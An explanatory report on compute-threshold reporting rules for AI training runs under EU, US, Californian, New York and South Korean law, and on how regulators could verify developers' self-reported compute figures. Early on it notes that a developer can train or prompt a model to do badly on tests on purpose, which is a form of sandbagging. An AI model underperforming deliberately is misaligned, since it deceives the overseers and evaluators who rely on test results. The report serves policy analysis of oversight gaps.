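# Reporting rules for large AI training runs: compute thresholds, developer documentation and verification

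## What a reporting rule for training runs asks, and what checking it would take

A reporting rule for AI training runs requires a developer, the company that trains an AI model, to notify a public authority about the model or keep records on it once the company has used more than a set amount of computation to train it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its main threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. A United States executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, set one at 10^26. The developer itself counts the operations, decides whether the count exceeds the threshold, and writes the documents that go to the authority.

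### Training, compute and FLOP

A model of the kind these laws cover is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, software feeds in a stretch of text and the model predicts what comes next. The software measures how far off the prediction was, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a body of text that can run to trillions of words. Every step consists of multiplications and additions, and the total number performed during training is the model's training compute.

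A compute threshold is a limit on the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used in a training run. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, which is the number of these operations it can perform each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. If it runs at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

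A single H100, a later Nvidia chip, would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand of them would need about a month. These estimates depend on the chip's peak speed and on how much of it training uses. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the peak as about 10^15 FLOP/s. (Heim and Koessler's paper has the same main title.) Real training reaches only 20% to 60% of the peak, because a chip spends part of its time waiting for data or for an earlier calculation to finish. This percentage is called the utilisation, and the estimates here assume 40%.

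Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of that much computing at roughly $7 million in 2024. They assumed that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and left out salaries and earlier experiments. At the same rent and 40% utilisation, the cost would be about $12.5 million, so their figure is useful mainly as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers who want to single out the most capable models would like to know about a model before anyone uses it, and preferably before it exists, but nobody can test what a model does until the developer has trained it. The developer can estimate the training compute earlier. It has to budget for thousands of chips running for months, and it can estimate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of data.

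Test scores come too late for this, and Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can also train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose. Compute is harder to game in this way because, if the training method stays the same, a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model.

Compute also tracks cost, so a well-placed threshold exempts university groups and small firms and covers companies that can afford the paperwork. It also tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls steadily as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. All of these links are loose, and Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, still call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They want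 to use it as a first filter to select models for closer inspection, much as EU law on online platforms singles out those with at least 45 million monthly users.

The most useful property of compute for verification is that it leaves physical traces. A company can copy data and code without outsiders noticing, but to train on ten thousand chips it has to buy or rent them, house them and power them. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, adds that the supply of chips is concentrated, with one manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that infrared imaging can pick up the heat of an undeclared data centre. People outside the developer therefore hold some evidence about a large run, whether or not the law requires them to share it.

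### Supplying papers and testing a claim

Under a documentation duty, the developer reports a compute figure and supplies records of the chips, the hours, the model's design, the data and the calculation behind it. An official can check these records for omissions, arithmetic errors and inconsistencies. This is useful for catching honest mistakes, but it only compares the developer's material with other material from the same developer.

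Erben and colleagues discuss a fairly demanding reporting rule, under which the authority requires two estimates of training compute and compares them. One estimate comes from the chips used and the hours they ran, and the other from model size and amount of data. A large gap would be suspicious. But a dishonest developer could adjust both estimates to match, and Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting.

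Technical verification means checking the claim against evidence that the developer did not write or select, such as a cloud company's billing records or an inspector's own reading of a power meter. According to the UN board's brief, self-reporting does not remove the need for this. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that reports from AI companies may not always be reliable because the incentive to obscure the results is growing.

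A digital signature on a record shows whether anyone has altered the contents since it was signed. *Position* (2026), a paper on documentation standards for AI, distinguishes the integrity of a record, which the signature guarantees, from its truthfulness, which needs outside validation. A developer can validly sign a false figure. But the signed record preserves what the developer claimed, so if contrary evidence turns up later, the developer cannot say it had reported something else.

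*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks with access to the model and a limited amount of non-public information. At the highest, they verify continuously, with a full understanding of the company's computing hardware, using methods designed to detect active deception. Ansari quotes the proposal as calling the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

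### What a check has to establish

An authority needs to know, among other things, whether the reported figure is correct. It can check this using evidence about the declared run, which is the training run the developer has told it about.

Checking completeness, meaning whether the developer has reported every run it should have, requires a different kind of evidence. Even perfect records of a declared run contain no information about an undeclared run on other chips, so the authority has to look everywhere a large run could have happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is about treaties between states, divides this task into accounting for all the computing done in known data centres and establishing that no hidden data centres exist.

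Technical proposals often address only part of verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to gather raw evidence of computing from the data that flows into and out of a group of chips. It places the prevention of undeclared computing resources "fully outside of the scope". This limit is reasonable for an engineering paper, but a regulator that adopted the method would still need a way to find training runs on undeclared resources.

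Another question is whether the documents describe the model people are using, since they can be accurate about a version the developer has since replaced. Developers update their models often, and Erben and colleagues observe that this makes it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified old one.

As a partial remedy, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) ties signed training records, including the chip type and the run's start and end times, to a digest of the model file. The digest is a short code that changes if the file changes. Anyone who has the file can recompute the digest and confirm that the records belong to that file. The developer still writes the records, so a match doesn't show that the compute figure is true. If a company offers its model only as an online service, the authority would first have to obtain the file.

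### An invented case

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a new model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth below the EU line. Its papers say that it rented 10,000 H100s for 26 days and achieved 40% utilisation. Twenty-six days is about 2.25 million seconds, so the sum is:

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2.25 million s × 0.40 ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The arithmetic is correct, and an authority with access to the cloud company's bill could confirm every figure in the calculation except the 40%. The company charged for the chips it rented out, so it has its own record of how many it supplied, of what type and for how long. Nvidia publishes the chips' peak speed.

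If utilisation could have been anywhere from 20% to 60%, the same bill is consistent with a run of anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. The developer would have crossed it at 45% utilisation. The peak speed is also uncertain, because it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, which the developer knows but the bill does not show. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the peak speed.

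Cloud companies have billing data and basic technical information on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think these companies could probably develop ways to recognise a large training run and measure the compute it used. They do not think the companies could verify finer details, such as the training data used, without looking at the customer's code and data.

| Fact about the run | Who has evidence of it besides the developer |
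|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The cloud company; the chip seller, if the developer bought its own |
| Hours of use | The cloud company |
| Electricity use | The cloud company; the grid operator, for the site as a whole |
| Utilisation | Nobody directly; the cloud company might estimate it from power and network readings |
| Number format | Nobody |
| Model size and amount of training data | Nobody |
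| Which trained version the company released | Nobody |

Some leading developers run their own data centres, so there is no independent cloud company to ask. The chip seller could still say how many H100s it had delivered. That would be enough to calculate the most computing the developer could do in a month, but not to tell what the computing was for. The grid operator could say that the site drew heavy, steady power for 26 days. But a climate simulation might use power in much the same way, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead someone to mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

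After the 26 days, the developer could move the model to a second cloud company and train it for another 2 × 10^24 FLOP before release. The recitals of the AI Act count this further training towards the total, which would then be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. All the records at the first cloud company would still match the developer's report, and the authority would have to find out that the second company was involved before it could ask that company for information. The documentation would describe the model as it was on day 26 rather than the version on sale.

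### What the existing rules rely on

Ansari, an engineering academic at the University of Chester, reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026. He concluded that all three rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None had set up an independent technical way to verify that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed the relevant runs. They also had no technical check for ways around a threshold, such as distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

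The finding's importance varies by jurisdiction. President Trump had already revoked the American order in January 2025. While it was in force, the order provided one source of information besides the developer, by requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train very capable models. Nobody had tested how accurate or complete such reports would be if a customer tried to evade them. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with developers, so there is no legally required figure to verify.

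The finding matters most in the EU, where the threshold is binding and the duties on developers have applied since August 2025. Heim and colleagues made much the same criticism in 2024 of the American order and the Act, which was then still a proposal. They said neither had developed practical means such as random spot checks or ways of gathering evidence.

The gaps Ansari found are technical. On the legal side, the EU authority can demand documents and information from the developer, and Erben and colleagues consider it highly feasible to compare estimates on that basis. They think the authority may need new law or voluntary cooperation to get records from cloud companies.

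## The compute thresholds in law and what each one triggers

The EU has two compute thresholds for AI models. The European Commission will normally treat a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, and its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must document it. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission and manage that risk. California, New York and South Korea use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as did the 2023 US executive order.

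### General-purpose models: 10^23 FLOP

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into other products. This definition has no compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains how the Commission will apply the Act, adds one. It says a model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language, including speech and computer code, or images or video from text.

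The Commission picked 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and a recital of the Act treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were unrepresentative because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

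The test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is narrow. A chess model trained with the same amount of compute is also too narrow, and it doesn't produce the kind of output the test requires. A model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. In a disputed case, the Commission would therefore have to look at the model's abilities as well as an accurate compute count. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

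The rules cover a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A model that customers never use directly can still count as being on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a service it provides to others. The Act does not cover models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

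A provider above the first threshold must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It does not have to notify anyone. The European Commission says in its published answers on the Act that it does not expect a notification for a model below 10^25 FLOP unless it has designated that model as a systemic risk. The developer in the invented case declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would not have to notify the Commission and would keep its compute figure in its own files until the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies, asked for it.

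Open-source release weakens the record further. A provider that releases a model under a genuinely free licence, with its parameters public, is exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities unless the model poses a systemic risk. The provider's own compute count initially determines whether it does. If an open-source provider mistakenly counts just under 10^25, it also escapes the duty to keep the documents an official would use to find the mistake. It would still have to publish the summary of training content, and outsiders could count the parameters in the released file, which they can't do with a closed model.

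### Systemic risk: 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the Act puts a model in the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider of a model in this class must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The open-source exemptions do not apply to models in this class.

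The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main training run starts, so the notice can be due before then. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute during training and for as long as the model is in use.

That last duty follows from how the Commission defines a model. Developers usually begin with pre-training, one long run on a very large body of data, and then refine the result many times. Under the guidelines, anything the same provider later does to the pre-trained model, before or after release, counts as work on the same model, even if the company sells the result under a new name. The compute for that work is therefore added to the model's total. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold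 if its provider later used another 3 × 10^24 to improve it.

The same definition also affects which deadline applies. Duties on new models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that this longer deadline can cover a product launched today, because the product may be built on an old pre-training run. It also accepts that determining which deadline applies may require technical details that are not public.

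A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it must prove that the model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute. Its evidence can include actual or forecast test results. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for an exception, because it regards them as ways to manage a systemic risk that the model still poses. It can reverse a decision in the provider's favor if it later learns that the provider's information was wrong or misleading.

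### Designation without a crossing

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. According to the European Commission, the criteria in an annex to the Act include test results, number of users, scalability and access to tools. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

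This power matters for verification because it does not depend on the compute figure. When officials doubt a declared figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP but can't prove that the true one is higher, they can still designate the model if it performs like the leading ones.

The two routes start the stricter duties at different times. A provider designated for its model's capabilities takes them on from the day it learns of the decision. If the Commission instead establishes that the model crossed 10^25 and the provider failed to notify, the duties apply from the moment of crossing, and the provider can be fined for the missing notice. A company that hid a crossing would therefore be better off being designated for capabilities, because it would not be punished for the earlier period. To penalize it for that period, the Commission needs evidence about the training run itself.

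### When another company modifies the model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. The Act does not say when this makes them providers. The Commission considers them providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it uses compute as the indicator. A company counts as a provider if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

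To apply this one-third rule, the company needs to know the original model's training compute, which the original developer may never have disclosed. The company often doesn't have this figure. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not.

The substitute can be far stricter than the rule it replaces. If the original model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. A company that doesn't know has a limit of about 3.3 × 10^24, six times lower. For an original model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk line, the two limits are 3 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^22, a ninety-fold difference. A modifying company's obligations to the regulator therefore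 depend on what it knew about someone else's training run, and only the original developer can confirm that run's size.

A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it only has to document its own changes. If the original model was classed as having systemic risk, the modified one is too, and the company must notify the European Commission and meet the stricter duties. The Commission thinks few modifications are currently large enough to make the modifying company a provider, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

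There appears to be a gap just below the threshold. In the invented case, the developer crossed the line by adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP of its own to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. If an unrelated company had done the extra training, it would have used 22% of the original compute, which is less than a third, so it would not be a provider on the compute test. The original developer would not have to count work that others did without its involvement. The same model, trained with the same total compute, would reach the market without either company having to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model, or argue that the change was significant despite the small amount of compute, but it would first have to notice the model.

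Officials may also have to decide whose work the extra training was, because training that a contractor does on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. The Commission says it will judge case by case whether training was done on the provider's behalf, and that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. Two companies with close commercial ties would have some room to describe the same work differently.

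### Whether the 10^25 figure has changed

The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, or add other measures alongside it, through a delegated act. This is a type of secondary legislation that takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states objects.

Pressure to raise the threshold began before the duties applied. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

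The Commission's answers on the Act still gave 10^25 as the current threshold that month. In July 2026 the EU adopted its first substantive amendment of the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The rules for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, continue as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The 10^25 threshold therefore appears to still apply, though it is clearly open to revision.

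Revising the threshold would change which providers have to report, but not what anyone can check. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, a provider that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to notify the Commission about it, and the Commission would no longer automatically receive that model's compute figure.

### The American federal rules of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set three thresholds. The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At the speeds assumed earlier, ten thousand H100 chips would need about ten months to perform that many. The second was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, and covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. The order counted integer (whole-number) operations as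 well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not have avoided the thresholds by switching to an integer format.

The third threshold applied to hardware. Any company that acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The machines had to be in one data centre and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. With H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each, that means about 100,000 chips. Running at 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days:

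10^26 FLOP ÷ (10^20 FLOP/s × 0.40) = 2.5 million s ≈ 29 days

The cluster threshold would have been easier to check than the model thresholds because it used the theoretical maximum speed. To check a report, an official would have needed to know only the number and type of chips, not their utilisation, and a seller's delivery records would have provided much of the evidence needed to confirm it.

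Developers of models above the thresholds had to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results, and about who held the models' parameters. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to turn these duties into a standing regulation. Companies would have had to notify it every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned within six months. The same would have applied to clusters above 10^20 operations per second, now with a network speed of more than 300 gigabits per second. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. Regular reports of plans would at least have created a record to check for consistency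 and against later events, such as the release of a model that no company had mentioned.

The Bureau had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting programme.

### California and New York

California revived the 10^26 figure in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents.

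A frontier developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It is then a large frontier developer, and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Revenue is much easier to confirm than compute, because accountants and tax authorities already examine it. But the revenue test applies only to companies over the compute threshold, so a company that understated its compute to stay below that threshold would avoid both sets of duties whatever its revenue.

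California's compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A firm that fine-tunes another company's finished frontier model with a small amount of compute therefore does not become a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule has a similar effect, but California's threshold is a fixed amount, so the modifying company only needs to know its own compute.

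SB 53 does not require developers to report their training compute to the state or include it in the published report on a model. A company below 10^26 operations files nothing under the act. If California's attorney general suspected that a company had crossed the threshold without complying, the attorney general would have to establish the compute figure as part of the case.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost test, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test for large developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the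 state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The change from spending to revenue makes verification harder. A regulator that collected computing bills to apply the spending test would also have had evidence of how much compute the company used for training, which revenue figures don't provide.

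Illinois has its own measure on frontier developers, SB 315. Its terms need to be read separately because, as New York's history shows, state laws on the same subject can differ substantially, and a bill can change substantially after the legislature has voted on it.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must still follow the state thresholds until Congress or a court overrides them.

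### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without parliament's approval. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A system qualifies only if it also meets criteria that take account of the state of the technology and the level of risk.

The duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. For a system above the compute threshold, the company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. As in the EU, the government receives filings only from companies that have concluded that the rule applies to them. These safety duties apply regardless of a company's revenue.

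### The rules side by side

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP and certain outputs (indicative) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notification (for a crossing), testing, risk management, incident reports, security | Applies since August 2025 |
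| EU, modified model | More than a third of the original's training compute (indicative) | Provider's duties for the modification; the stricter duties if the original posed systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
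| US Commerce Department proposal | More than 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly notices, answers to questions | Never took effect |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Published model reports, incident reports; risk framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for large developers | Incident reports; risk framework for large developers | Takes effect January 2027 |
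| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP and further criteria | Risk management, results sent to the ministry | In force since January 2026 |

None of the rules in the table requires anyone other than the developer to check the compute figure. The EU comes closest, because a provider that notifies must state its figure and explain how it reached it, and the AI Office can ask for more information. But the AI Office is not required to ask, and a provider that puts its compute below 10^25 sends no figure.

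## How well training compute identifies the models the rules are meant for

Lawmakers want to find the models that could do serious damage. They use training compute to identify them because they expect the most capable models, and so the riskiest, to have used the most compute. Even if an authority could verify every compute figure exactly, it would only know how much arithmetic went into each model. If lawmakers' expectation is wrong often enough, a regulator could receive accurate reports and still miss the models the rules are meant for.

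### The case for compute as a first filter

The case for using compute depends on its link to a model's abilities, which Heim and Koessler acknowledge is uneven. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, but abilities can seem to arrive in jumps. Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI describe one such jump in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or subtract, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests mark answers as right or wrong, with no partial credit. Pistillo and colleagues reply that for many tasks a right answer is what matters.

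Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore want duties to match the quality of the measure that triggers them. A crude measure like compute should mainly trigger notification and testing, and the safeguards a company needs should then depend on the test results. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before beginning a thorough ecological risk assessment.

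Mistakes also do fairly little harm under a registration rule, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). If the rule covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. This is a good argument for requiring notification, but a weaker one for the EU's full set of obligations for models with systemic risk. It also hardly applies to dangerous models below the threshold.

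### Hooker's objections and the replies

The best-known critic is Hooker, who headed the research lab of Cohere, a language model developer, when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Erben and colleagues responded to her in their study for the Joint Research Centre. Heim is one of that study's four authors, so it is not an independent assessment of his earlier paper.

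Hooker's main objection is that the link between compute and capability is unstable. On a public leaderboard, she found that small models regularly beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. Llama-3 was also the newer model, so part of its advantage may come from better methods and data. The comparison doesn't show that a developer using today's methods can cut compute without losing capability.

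Erben and colleagues accept that smaller models will keep catching up with older, larger ones, but argue that the Commission need not lower the threshold for everyone because it can designate such models individually. The Commission would still have to discover those models first.

Hooker also objected that no government had justified its choice of threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her essay, contrasts compute thresholds with the threshold for low birth weight, which is backed by clear evidence of how birth weight relates to harm. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their reasoning. They suggest setting the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number the authority could examine properly. This would justify a particular figure, but on the basis of the regulator's capacity rather than the level of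 compute at which models become dangerous.

Another objection is that training compute does not reflect the quality of the data. Erben and colleagues themselves give an example from GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on it. Researchers then raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute, by fine-tuning it on high-quality synthetic data generated by other models. Small models still seem less flexible than large ones across different kinds of problem.

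The reply to Hooker on data quality is that regulators should adjust the threshold as data improves. The direction of the adjustment depends on the regulator's aim. If better data allows a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to do what once took 10^25, a regulator that wants to cover every model with that ability has to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it because they want to find the most advanced models, which have tended to use more compute each year.

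The AI Act supports Erben and colleagues' reading, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model with abilities that worried lawmakers in 2024 can then fall out of scope once better models exist. Erben and colleagues accept this drawback partly because they expect society to adapt, for instance by using newer AI to defend against the risks of older AI. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that could bring many old models into scope.

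Hooker objects that the laws do not properly specify how to count FLOP, and Erben and colleagues answer with standard methods of calculation and two separate estimates. She also objects that any fixed number will soon be out of date, and they answer that experts should continuously review the threshold.

A model can do better on a hard problem by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers and picking the best, but the compute this uses after training doesn't count as training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold could in this way become as powerful as those above it. There are limits, and a model of GPT-4's generation might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more computation. But the paper also reproduces results in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in computation.

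Adding this computation to the threshold would be awkward because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model. Erben and colleagues leave it out because, they argue, companies further down the supply chain decide how much to use. They would count it if a developer used these techniques as part of training. Their argument is weak when the developer sells its own model as an online service and sets the limits on reasoning itself, as OpenAI does with o1, which their study cites as an example of the technique.

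### Efficiency, reinforcement learning and GPT-5

Research cited by Pistillo and colleagues estimates that better algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted the Act in June 2024 would have taken about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP by September 2026, after three doublings. The developer in the invented case, with its 9 × 10^24 FLOP, could have matched a 2024 model trained with about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a rough extrapolation, and Erben and colleagues note that experiments to measure efficiency at the largest scale are prohibitively expensive.

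Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that the threshold gives companies another reason to economise on compute, on top of the cost of chips. Erben and colleagues see the same pressure and worry that it might discourage useful research. For example, merging two separately trained models adds their compute together without a proportionate rise in capabilities.

The balance between the main training run (pre-training) and later refinement has also changed. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much, and the largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Yet refinements after pre-training could improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times.

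The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model, R1, on post-training. Erben and colleagues admit that they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier. They knew of no other developer of reasoning models that had published such details, so DeepSeek's figure may not be typical.

The EU's total includes post-training, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. But an operation used in post-training can add much more capability than one used in pre-training, and some refinements take very little compute. The research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model to prefer answers that another model had rated highly. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The model's average test score rose from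 58.2 to 61.2.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks which models exceed 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. This is hard to reconcile with a claim Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made in defence of thresholds when GPT-4 was current, that "frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute".

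The damage to the EU rule is limited because both models very likely used more than 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold can select the right group of models even if compute ranks the models within it wrongly. But Erben and colleagues describe how compute thresholds could fail altogether. If developers kept reusing existing pre-trained models and improving them with post-training that uses little compute, capabilities would advance while total compute barely moved. They saw no sign of this when they wrote. GPT-5 suggests that it can happen to some degree, but it is only one model.

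### How many models, and where to put the line

Outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP, because many developers don't publish their compute. Epoch AI examines the companies known for large models, then searches public leaderboards for others. It looks for models that score at least as well as the weakest of three early models it believes exceeded 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. This method relies on the link between compute and performance, which Hooker disputes. As training becomes more efficient, more models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP will reach those scores, so a good score is only a reason to examine a model more closely.

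Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to project the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their estimates range from 25 to 2,007 models across the whole projection, and they note that aggressive projections give hundreds by 2026. A regulator would struggle to plan its staffing from such a wide range.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a lower forecast, even though it is for a later date. Its median is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were about to cross the line, which fits this forecast better than it fits hundreds by 2026.

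Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think 10^25 would cover too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They propose that the authority review the figure twice a year, considering how many models it covers and how much recent models and efficiency have improved. Elsewhere in the study, they lean towards a permanent expert body that would assess the threshold continuously.

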